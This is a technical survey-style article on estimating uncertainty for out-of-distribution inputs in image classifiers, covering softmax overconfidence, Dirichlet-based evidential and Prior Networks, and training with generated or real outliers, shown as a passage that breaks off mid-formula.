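# Evidential Neural Networks and Generated Outliers for Estimating Uncertainty on Unfamiliar Inputs

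## Overconfident classifiers and the measurement of uncertainty

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a list of classes fixed before training, and attaches a probability to the choice. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of these classes, and it usually assigns them to one anyway, often with high probability. Researchers studying uncertainty estimation look for a number that rises on such inputs, so that a system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. One approach is the evidential neural network, which outputs a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of the single set a standard network outputs. Another approach adds artificial examples that belong to none of the classes to the training data and penalises the network for confidence on them. Since 2020, researchers have also combined the two.

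Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). A training outlier is a real or artificial OOD example used in training.

### Softmax and the missing answer

The last layer of a standard classifier produces one real-valued score per class. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

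$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators, so the outputs always sum to one. Suppose the classes are dog, cat and horse, and the scores are 4, 1 and 0. Softmax gives dog a probability of 0.94. If the scores are instead −6, −9 and −10, which one might take as a sign that the picture shows none of the three, softmax still gives dog 0.94, because only the differences between scores affect the result. The least confident output is $1/K$ for every class, and it has to represent both a picture that resembles all the classes equally and one that resembles none.

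A classifier can be given an extra output for "none of these", but this requires training examples of "none", and the network may learn little beyond those examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested this on a classifier for ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with photographs of house numbers as the "none" examples. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary test images, the extra class detected 99.6% of house numbers, but 0.0% of both random noise and the images from two other photograph collections.

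It is easy to make a classifier overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax. A small increase in one score can change the output greatly, so near-uniform outputs are rare.

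*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks becomes highly confident on almost any input that is scaled up far enough. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region it never leaves, where each score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the class with the highest rate and the others then grows without limit, so that class's softmax probability tends to one. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, a condition that ordinary training is very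 unlikely to break.

Real images have bounded pixel values, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence, then projected the images back into the valid pixel range. A standard network that classifies the same ten kinds of animals and vehicles still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the resulting images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that one network design with an extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. But an unfamiliar photograph may lie close to the training data, where the guarantee does not apply.

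The largest softmax probability is still the standard confidence score. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that it leaves out a lot of information. The last internal layer of one common image model has 768 dimensions, and at any given input, a small change along 767 of them leaves the score unchanged to first order.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the known classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The collection has no class for the barb. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the image looks different, as when a classifier that learned street scenes by day meets the same kinds of car at night. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution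 Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, so an image can show either or both. Formally, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ but leaves $P(y \mid x)$, the relation of label to input, unchanged, while semantic shift adds new values of $y$.

A classifier should usually abstain under semantic shift, because every available answer is wrong, but it should still find the right answer under covariate shift, where one exists. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take this view but make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where designers may want a system to refuse anything unlike its training data. Medical images shift easily. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists image quality, acquisition protocol and subject group among the causes, and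 traces many cases to data from a different centre. A high uncertainty score on a scan from a new hospital can therefore be a success or a false alarm, depending on how well the classifier copes with that hospital's scans.

Uncertainty has different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from overlap between classes. For example, a scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 would be just as ambiguous with more training data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink with more data. The label of a 7 with a crossbar, for example, is uncertain if the training set has only a few crossed sevens. Distributional uncertainty comes from a mismatch between the test input and the training data, as when someone shows the letter K to a digit classifier.

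Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, gave each source its own factor. Write $\pi$ for a vector of class probabilities, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $D$ for the training data. Then

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{P(y \mid \pi)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \; \underbrace{p(\pi \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}} \; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}} \; d\pi \, d\theta$$

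Earlier Bayesian methods had no middle factor and treated distributional uncertainty as part of epistemic uncertainty, which they estimated from the disagreement among many networks or among many random variants of one network. This takes extra computing time. Most evidential methods train a single network and fix $\theta$ at one value. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) note in *Prior and Posterior Networks* that this rules out estimating epistemic uncertainty from the weights. The spread of the middle factor must then represent both distributional and epistemic uncertainty, and researchers dispute whether it can.

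### The Dirichlet distribution

For the middle factor nearly all of this research uses the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class-probability vectors. It has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class, and its density is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_{k} \Gamma(\alpha_k)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers. The sum $S$ is the Dirichlet strength, or precision. The mean probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k / S$, and for a given mean, a larger $S$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around it.

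The parameters behave like counts. Each class starts with a parameter of 1, which makes all probability vectors equally likely, and each observation of a class adds 1 to its parameter, as Bayes' rule prescribes. Evidential networks output such counts directly, called evidence, and ignorance is often scored by the vacuity, $K/S$. With ten classes, forty observations of the first class give the parameters (41, 1, …, 1). The mean is then 0.82 for the first class and 0.02 for each of the others, which is a confident prediction. Four observations of every class give (5, …, 5), and no observations leave (1, …, 1).

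These last two have the same mean, 0.1 for every class, but strengths of 50 and 10. Under (5, …, 5), the probability of any one class has a standard deviation of 0.04, so we know fairly well that the classes are about equally likely. Under (1, …, 1), the standard deviation is 0.09 and every probability vector is equally likely. A softmax classifier supplies only the mean, which cannot distinguish known ambiguity from ignorance. Malinin and Gales show that if $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the softmax output is the mean of the Dirichlet. Ten scores of 1.61 correspond to (5, …, 5) and ten scores of 0 to (1, …, 1), yet the softmax outputs are identical. Standard training does not take the strength into account, so nothing in it makes the strength meaningful.

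### Scores for a single input

A system needs one number to compare with a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy of the Dirichlet's mean measures total uncertainty, whatever its source. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ when ten classes are equally likely.

Mutual information subtracts the aleatoric part. It is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of the probability vectors that the Dirichlet generates:

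$$I(y, \pi) = H\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi)\big]$$

The two terms nearly cancel if every plausible vector is close to uniform, but a gap remains if the vectors differ widely, because their mean is then flatter than most of them. Mutual information thus measures how much we would learn about $\pi$ from the true label.

Differential entropy applies the entropy formula to the Dirichlet density itself, with an integral in place of the sum:

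$$h = -\int p(\pi) \ln p(\pi) \, d\pi$$

It can be negative, and it reaches its maximum when the density is flat. The ten-class examples come out as follows.

| Parameters | Strength | Entropy of the mean | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (41, 1, …, 1) | 50 | 0.87 | 0.08 | −26.22 |
| (5, …, 5) | 50 | 2.30 | 0.09 | −16.95 |
| (1, …, 1) | 10 | 2.30 | 0.37 | −12.80 |

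Entropy does not separate the last two rows. Mutual information separates them clearly and is almost the same in the first two, which have equal strength. Differential entropy puts all three rows in order, but it also rises by more than nine between the first two, where only the ambiguity changes. Malinin and Gales recommend differential entropy for detecting OOD inputs but acknowledge that it also captures some data uncertainty.

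Training penalties need a further quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{k} P(k) \ln \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

For densities, an integral replaces the sum. The KL divergence is the average, over outcomes from $P$, of the log of how much more probable $P$ makes the outcome than $Q$ does. It is zero only if the two distributions agree, and its value depends on their order. Let $U$ be uniform over ten classes and let $P$ give 0.991 to one class and 0.001 to each of the rest. Then KL($P \,\|\, U$) is 2.23 and KL($U \,\|\, P$) is 3.92. As $P$ approaches certainty, KL($P \,\|\, U$) never exceeds 2.30 but KL($U \,\|\, P$) grows without bound, so a penalty based on KL($U \,\|\, P$) is much larger for extremely confident predictions. The KL divergence can also compare Dirichlet distributions. The divergence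 from the flat Dirichlet (1, …, 1) is 4.15 for (5, …, 5) and 13.42 for (41, 1, …, 1).

### Datasets and measures of detection

Most experiments train a classifier on one image collection and use another as the OOD test. The collections are small by current standards:

- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in grey and 28 pixels square.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes of animal and vehicle.
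- SVHN has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits from photographs of house numbers.
- LSUN, in the version that these experiments use, supplies 10,000 test images of ten kinds of scene, such as classrooms.
- TinyImageNet supplies 10,000 test images in 200 classes of object. Experimenters shrink these and the LSUN images to 32 pixels square to match CIFAR-10.

Some dataset pairings are much easier than others. Malinin and Gales expected good results when CIFAR-10 was paired with house numbers, which look very different from its animals and vehicles. They were more impressed by success on TinyImageNet, which also shows real objects.

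The most common measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Of the nine ID–OOD pairs, only one is in the wrong order, the ID input at 0.6 and the OOD input at 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

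AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. The digit classifier that averaged 91% confidence on noise still had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling noise from digits, because it was usually even more confident on real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as measures of confidence but useful for detection.

A deployed system has to pick a threshold, and the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate measures performance at one such threshold. ID inputs count as positives, and the threshold is set so that the system accepts 95% of them. The true negative rate is then the share of OOD inputs that the system rejects. Many papers report the complement, the false positive rate, which is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts.

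A network can score much worse on this measure than on AUROC. Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 0.85 against SVHN, but at the 95% setting it rejected only 21.7% of the house numbers. Much larger and newer models still perform poorly when the unfamiliar classes resemble the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 images from the ImageNet-1k test data that, like the barb, belong to none of its 1,000 classes. No combination of model and detection method they tested rejected more than 49% of these images at the 95% setting, and the best classifier with ordinary supervised training on ImageNet-1k rejected 35.6%.

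### Models that generate images

Training outliers have to come from somewhere, and a generative model, which produces new examples resembling its training data, can supply them. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014, consist of two networks in competition. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between them on a shared objective:

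$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The discriminator's updates raise this quantity by improving its guesses, and the generator's updates lower it by making generated images harder to distinguish from real ones. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists the known weaknesses: training is unstable, results are hard to reproduce, and the generator may produce only a few kinds of image (mode collapse).

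A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images and restore them. Its encoder maps an image to a small Gaussian distribution in a space of short codes, and its decoder turns a random code from that distribution back into an image. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the KL divergence between the encoder's Gaussian and a standard Gaussian. The KL term keeps the codes of different images close together around the origin, so that a random code drawn from the standard Gaussian usually decodes to a plausible image. VAEs train more stably than GANs, but their images tend to be blurry. A VAE can also produce outliers if one encodes a training image, changes its code slightly, and decodes the result.

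Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, a fixed procedure mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion that depends on a step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\, \epsilon$$

Here $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, often over dozens or hundreds of steps. This is slower than using a GAN or a VAE, which need a single pass, but the images are sharp and varied. Many diffusion models also accept a text description or a class label as a guide, so a designer can ask for a particular kind of outlier.

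## 2017 to 2019: penalties on outliers generated near the training data

Standard training data contains no inputs from outside the known classes, so training never penalises a classifier for being confident on them. In 2017 Lee and colleagues added such a penalty and trained a GAN to generate the outliers for it, though the penalty has since proved more useful than the GAN.

### The confidence loss

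Lee and colleagues call their training objective the confidence loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln P_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, P_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the correct label of each ID example. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, is the average KL divergence from the uniform distribution $U$ to the network's output on outliers. It is zero when the network gives every class probability $1/K$.

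Lee and colleagues use KL($U \,\|\, P$) rather than KL($P \,\|\, U$), and this order corrects the network most strongly where it is most overconfident. The derivative of KL($U \,\|\, P$) with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. If the network gives an outlier a probability of 0.991 for one of ten classes and 0.001 for each of the others, the derivative for the top score is 0.89, close to the maximum of 0.9. With KL($P \,\|\, U$), it would be only 0.06 and would shrink towards zero as the network became certain.

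Because its target is a uniform softmax output, the confidence loss still cannot separate unfamiliarity from ambiguity.

### Near and far outliers in a toy problem

The loss needs samples from $P_{\text{out}}$, but the space of possible outliers is too large to cover. Lee and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to argue that a few well-placed outliers are enough. Two classes, each a Gaussian cluster, lie in a square that runs from −50 to 50 on both axes. They trained a small network on these clusters and 100 outliers.

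When the outliers came from the whole square, the network remained overconfident in areas around the clusters. When they came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only on the clusters, and its predictions were close to uniform everywhere else, including the outer area with no outliers. The smaller square has about a sixth of the area, so the same 100 points lie much closer together around the data. Lee and colleagues expected that using many more points from the large square would work as well, but generating enough points is infeasible for images.

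They concluded that outliers near the training data are the most useful, because low confidence at the boundary of the data might spread to the whole space outside it. They offered this as an intuition, without proof. A hundred points can surround two clusters in a plane, but surrounding a set of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, would take far more. Their evidence from images is indirect. For a classifier of house numbers, photographs from TinyImageNet and LSUN made better training outliers than Gaussian noise did, but photographs differ from noise in many ways besides being closer to house numbers.

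### A generator for the boundary

To get outliers near the data without collecting any, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier $\theta$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ together:

$$\min_G \max_D \min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\ln P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta(y \mid x))\big]}_{\text{uncertainty on generated images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\big[\ln(1 - D(x))\big]}_{\text{GAN}}$$

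Only the classifier affects the classification term. The GAN term is the standard GAN loss, which rewards the generator for images that look like training data. The classifier lowers the middle term by becoming less confident on the generated images, and the generator lowers it by producing images on which the classifier is already unsure.

Suppose the classifier is confident on the training data and predicts a uniform distribution everywhere else. The middle term is then large for generated images inside the data and almost zero for those outside, while the GAN term penalises images far from the data. The generator therefore does best by producing images at the edge of the data. Lee and colleagues justified this by treating $\exp(\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, P_\theta))$ as an approximation to the density of the training data. But the approximation is reasonable only if the classifier's confidence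 already falls off outside the data, which is what the training is meant to achieve.

In a demonstration with two Gaussian clusters, an ordinary GAN generated points throughout the clusters, while the new generator's points lay around the edges of the clusters. On MNIST, the new generator's images looked less like digits than an ordinary GAN's, although some still resembled digits. Both demonstrations used a fixed classifier that had already been trained to be uncertain on outliers, which were points from a box around the clusters in the first and Gaussian noise in the second.

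### Why convergence does not follow

Each round of joint training takes one gradient step for the discriminator, one for the generator and one for the classifier. The discriminator's step raises the objective, so the value can go up and down indefinitely. This contradicts the claim by Lee and colleagues that every step lowers the objective and that the procedure must therefore converge.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, give a very small counterexample. All the real data sit at the point 0, the generator produces a single point $a$, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope $b$. The objective is $f(ab)$ plus a constant, for a smooth function $f$, and its only equilibrium is $a = b = 0$. If the generator descends and the discriminator ascends in very small steps, then

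$$\dot a = -b\, f'(ab), \qquad \dot b = a\, f'(ab), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\big(a^2 + b^2\big) = -2ab\, f'(ab) + 2ab\, f'(ab) = 0$$

The pair $(a, b)$ stays at a constant distance from the equilibrium and circles it forever. Mescheder and colleagues also observed stable cycles with alternating steps of ordinary size. If $\beta$ is zero, Lee and colleagues' objective splits into a classifier and an ordinary GAN, which can cycle in this way, so no general guarantee of convergence is possible for the objective.

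Mescheder and colleagues prove that certain penalties on the discriminator's gradient restore convergence near the equilibrium, but Lee and colleagues' algorithm uses none of them. No general convergence guarantee has appeared since for the plain alternating method. Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, observed convergence, cycling and divergence in GAN training. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, proposed a method that provably reaches a local equilibrium for smooth objectives, but it relies on second derivatives. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists cycling and the lack of equilibrium guarantees as limitations of alternating gradients in such problems.

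The method can still work in practice, but its results come from networks whose training stopped after a fixed 100 passes through the data, not from a solution of the objective.

### Seen and unseen outliers

Lee and colleagues first tested the confidence loss with real outliers, using CIFAR-10 photographs for a house-number classifier and house numbers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then replaced the real outliers with ones from the joint generator. The table gives the true negative rate, in percent, at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

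| ID data | OOD test | Standard training | Real outliers | Joint generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 47.4 | 99.9 (seen) | 90.1 |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 13.7 | 99.8 (seen) | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6 | 9.9 | 35.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0 | 10.5 | 39.1 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, training on house numbers as outliers made the network almost perfect at rejecting house numbers but slightly worse at rejecting images from the other test sources. Lee and colleagues suggest that house numbers do not cover those sources. CIFAR-10 photographs are much more varied, and using them as training outliers helped the house-number classifier reject outliers from every source.

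The joint generator improved on standard training in all six rows without hurting classification accuracy, and it beat samples from an ordinary GAN in every case. But the CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted about 61% of the LSUN images. It was also weak to begin with, classifying only 80% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its AUROC against house numbers was 0.47 with standard training and 0.67 with the generator. The standard network of Hein and colleagues, a different design with 91% accuracy, reached 0.85 without any outliers. A better classifier may thus improve detection more than the generator does.

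The tuning raises a more serious doubt. For each OOD test source, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and used them to choose among 126 combinations of $\beta$, batch size and learning rate. They also report the best test result for each method. The "unseen" sources therefore influenced the choice of settings, though not the gradient updates. In deployment, no sample of the unfamiliar inputs would be available for tuning.

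*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reran the published code with its default settings and one network for all test sources. It set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and measured the share of ID inputs that raised a false alarm, which reverses the roles of ID and OOD inputs in the table above. For CIFAR-10, adding the GAN raised the false alarm rate from 32.3% to 37.3%, while the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.881 to 0.896. The default settings may understate the method's performance, but most of its advantage seems to depend on the tuning.

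### Gaps in the boundary and confidence beyond it

The approach works only if the generator covers the whole boundary of the training data and low confidence there extends to inputs farther away. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) disputes both assumptions.

On coverage, they point out that the generator in the two-cluster demonstration had help from a classifier that could already identify the outliers. When they trained everything jointly from the start, the generator missed part of the boundary. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, repeated the test with two classes on opposite parts of a sphere in three dimensions. Even after much tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but left much of its edge uncovered. The uncertainty term does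 not reward the generator for spreading its points out. Lee and colleagues had tried to fix this by adding a term that penalises similarity between generated images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it raised the true negative rate on LSUN from 39.1% to 49.1% but lowered it on house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%.

Vernekar and colleagues placed outliers along the boundary of two-dimensional data and still found high confidence far away. This can happen because equal class scores at the boundary do not determine how the scores change beyond it. Suppose the scores of two classes are equal at the outliers, as the penalty requires, and their difference then changes by 0.1 for each unit of distance. Fifty units further out, the difference is 5, and softmax gives one class a probability of 0.993. A theorem by Hein and colleagues extends this result to almost every direction for networks with ReLU units,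 whatever loss they were trained with.

The theorem does not cover images directly, but Hein and colleagues also found that an image classifier trained to be uncertain on outliers may still be confident on images near them. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to be uncertain on smoothed noise images, and its average confidence on new noise images fell to 10%, the minimum for ten classes. They then searched near each noise image for the input that gave the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence on the inputs they found was 98.5%. Because the search targeted the worst cases, confidence may be lower on ordinary inputs near the outliers.

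Vernekar and colleagues recommend an extra "none of these" class instead of the uniform target. Far from the training data, a ReLU network will give some class nearly all the probability. This does no harm if that class is "none of these", but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be. How well an extra class works also depends heavily on the choice of outliers, as Lee and colleagues' test with house numbers showed. Even with far more varied outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues found that an extra class did somewhat worse than the uniform target.

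To cover the boundary more evenly, Vernekar and colleagues replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder that takes the class label as an additional input. They made outliers in two ways:

- They shifted a training image in a direction that leads away from the surface of images the decoder can produce. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and codes of 8 numbers, there are 776 independent directions of this kind.
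- They decoded codes from a shell around each class, at the distance that encloses 95% of its training codes.

Vernekar and colleagues then trained a classifier with an extra class, using both kinds. In one test the ID data were Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing, and the OOD data were handwritten digits. At the 95% setting, the new classifier accepted 4.1% of the digits, compared with 87.4% for Lee and colleagues' method and 84.5% for a plain softmax classifier. For each ID dataset, Vernekar and colleagues chose their settings with one OOD source and kept them for the other sources.

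The advantage disappeared on a harder test, in which the classifier learned the digits 0 to 4 and was then given 5 to 9. The new method accepted 23.0% of the unknown digits, compared with 21.9% for Lee and colleagues' method and 18.2% for the plain classifier. Outliers close to the data should help most in such a case. The evidence is mixed, however, because the new method did best on a similar split of the clothing classes, where it accepted 19.7% of the unknown items, compared with 55.8% for Lee and colleagues' method and 73.5% for the plain classifier. All the tests used small greyscale images.

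### Looking for confident mistakes

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) trains its generator to maximize the objective that Lee and colleagues' generator minimizes, because a classifier learns little from generated images on which it is already uncertain. The generator produces images that the discriminator can easily tell from real data but that the classifier confidently assigns to a class. The classifier then trains to be uncertain on those images. As the classifier improves, the generator has to produce different images to get confident predictions.

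The generator raises KL($P \,\|\, U$), while the classifier lowers the reverse, KL($U \,\|\, P$), because that divergence has stronger gradients. For a classifier of handwritten characters, the generator produced well-defined fragments of characters, whereas Lee and colleagues' generator produced whole characters. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers, ImageNet and LSUN as test data, the new method's AUROC averaged about 12% higher than the boundary generator's. Sricharan and Srivastava do not show that their generator finds all kinds of mistake, and it has an even larger space to search because the discriminator no longer keeps it near the data.

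Hein and colleagues looked for confident mistakes without using a generator. Their method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), starts from a smoothed noise image and takes 40 gradient steps towards higher confidence within the same limit of 0.3 per pixel. The classifier then trains on the result. After this training, a stronger search around the noise images reached an average confidence of 11.2%, compared with 98.5% when training used the noise images alone.

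ACET also reduced confidence much further from the data, but could not remove it. The pixel values of a typical noise image had to be multiplied by 8 before a standard CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and by 45 before the ACET network did. When the scaled images were projected back into the valid pixel range, the share with more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For the house-number classifier, that share was still 50.2%.

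On real images, the benefit depended on the test set. The CIFAR-10 network's true negative rate on house numbers rose from 21.7% to 88.2%, although noise is far from the boundary of CIFAR-10. The rate fell slightly on LSUN classrooms, from 33.3% to 32.3%, and barely changed on CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 other classes. Noise outliers seem to teach a network to reject images with unfamiliar low-level structure, but not photographs of unfamiliar things.

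### Outlier exposure with real photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues used real outliers instead of generated ones. In their method, outlier exposure, a trained classifier briefly continues training on its original data and a large, varied collection of outliers. The penalty is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the output, which equals KL($U \,\|\, P$) plus the constant $\ln K$, so it is the same penalty Lee and colleagues used, applied to different outliers.

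The outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of images from the web, with all CIFAR images removed. The experiments often used only about 1% of the collection, and 50,000 images worked almost as well. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight of the penalty in advance, using noise and distorted ID images as validation data, and tested each network on outliers from many sources. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure reduced the average false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% and raised the AUROC from 0.893 to 0.978. When they applied it to the network they had trained with the GAN, the false alarm rate fell from 37.3% to 11.8%.

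The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers reached an average area under the precision–recall curve of 78.5%, a detection measure that takes the rarity of outliers into account. Using thirty classes raised the average to 85.1%, and adding more classes improved it very little. In-distribution images with added noise were useless as outliers because the network memorised the noise pattern.

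A collection this broad probably contains images similar to those in some of the tests, which makes those tests easier than tests on truly unfamiliar images. But similarity cannot explain all of the improvement, because a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis.

Unfamiliar classes that resemble the known ones remained difficult to detect. With outlier exposure, a CIFAR-100 classifier's false alarm rate against CIFAR-10 images fell from 64.9% to 62.1%. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, tested on 69 other kinds, the rate rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the outliers that the network found hardest. Detection improved on the hardest test images but became slightly worse on noise. The decline on noise would be unexpected if low confidence near the data spread outwards by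 itself.

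## 2018 to 2020: Prior Networks trained with outliers

The confidence loss gives no way to tell unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. This distinction matters because a designer can collect and label more examples like the unfamiliar inputs, but more examples will not make an ambiguous input less ambiguous. Malinin and Gales therefore trained a network, which they called a Prior Network, to output a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. They extended the outlier penalty from the mean of this distribution to the whole distribution.

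### Three shapes on the simplex

Malinin and Gales arrange aleatoric, distributional and epistemic uncertainty in a hierarchy. Uncertainty about the weights makes the Dirichlet uncertain, and a widely spread Dirichlet makes the class probabilities uncertain.

With three classes, the possible probability vectors form a triangle, called the simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one class, and the centre gives every class a probability of 1/3. A Prior Network should produce a different shape on the simplex for each kind of input:

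- a narrow peak at the correct corner for a clear ID input, as with Dir(98, 1, 1);
- a narrow peak at the centre for an ID input that could equally be any of the three classes, as with Dir(34, 34, 34);
- a flat distribution for an OOD input, Dir(1, 1, 1).

An ensemble of networks is an indirect way to reach the same goal. Each network's prediction is one point on the simplex, and ideally the points cluster for familiar inputs and scatter for unfamiliar ones, but designers have little control over how they scatter. A Prior Network outputs the whole distribution in one pass, and its training targets specify the shape that distribution should have.

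### Why cross-entropy leaves the strength undetermined

The softmax output is the mean of a Dirichlet with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, and the cross-entropy depends only on this mean. In the earlier example of dog, cat and horse, the scores 4, 1 and 0 give a strength of 58.3 and the scores −6, −9 and −10 give a strength of 0.003, but the loss is the same for both.

The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero, so the loss never pushes all the scores up or down together. Ulmer and colleagues call the three shapes idealised because ordinary training does not push a network to produce them.

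### The 2018 loss and its outliers

Malinin and Gales supplied the incentive with a target Dirichlet for every training input:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \hat\alpha) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \alpha(x))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{out}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\pi; 1, \dots, 1) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\pi; \alpha(x))\big)\big]$$

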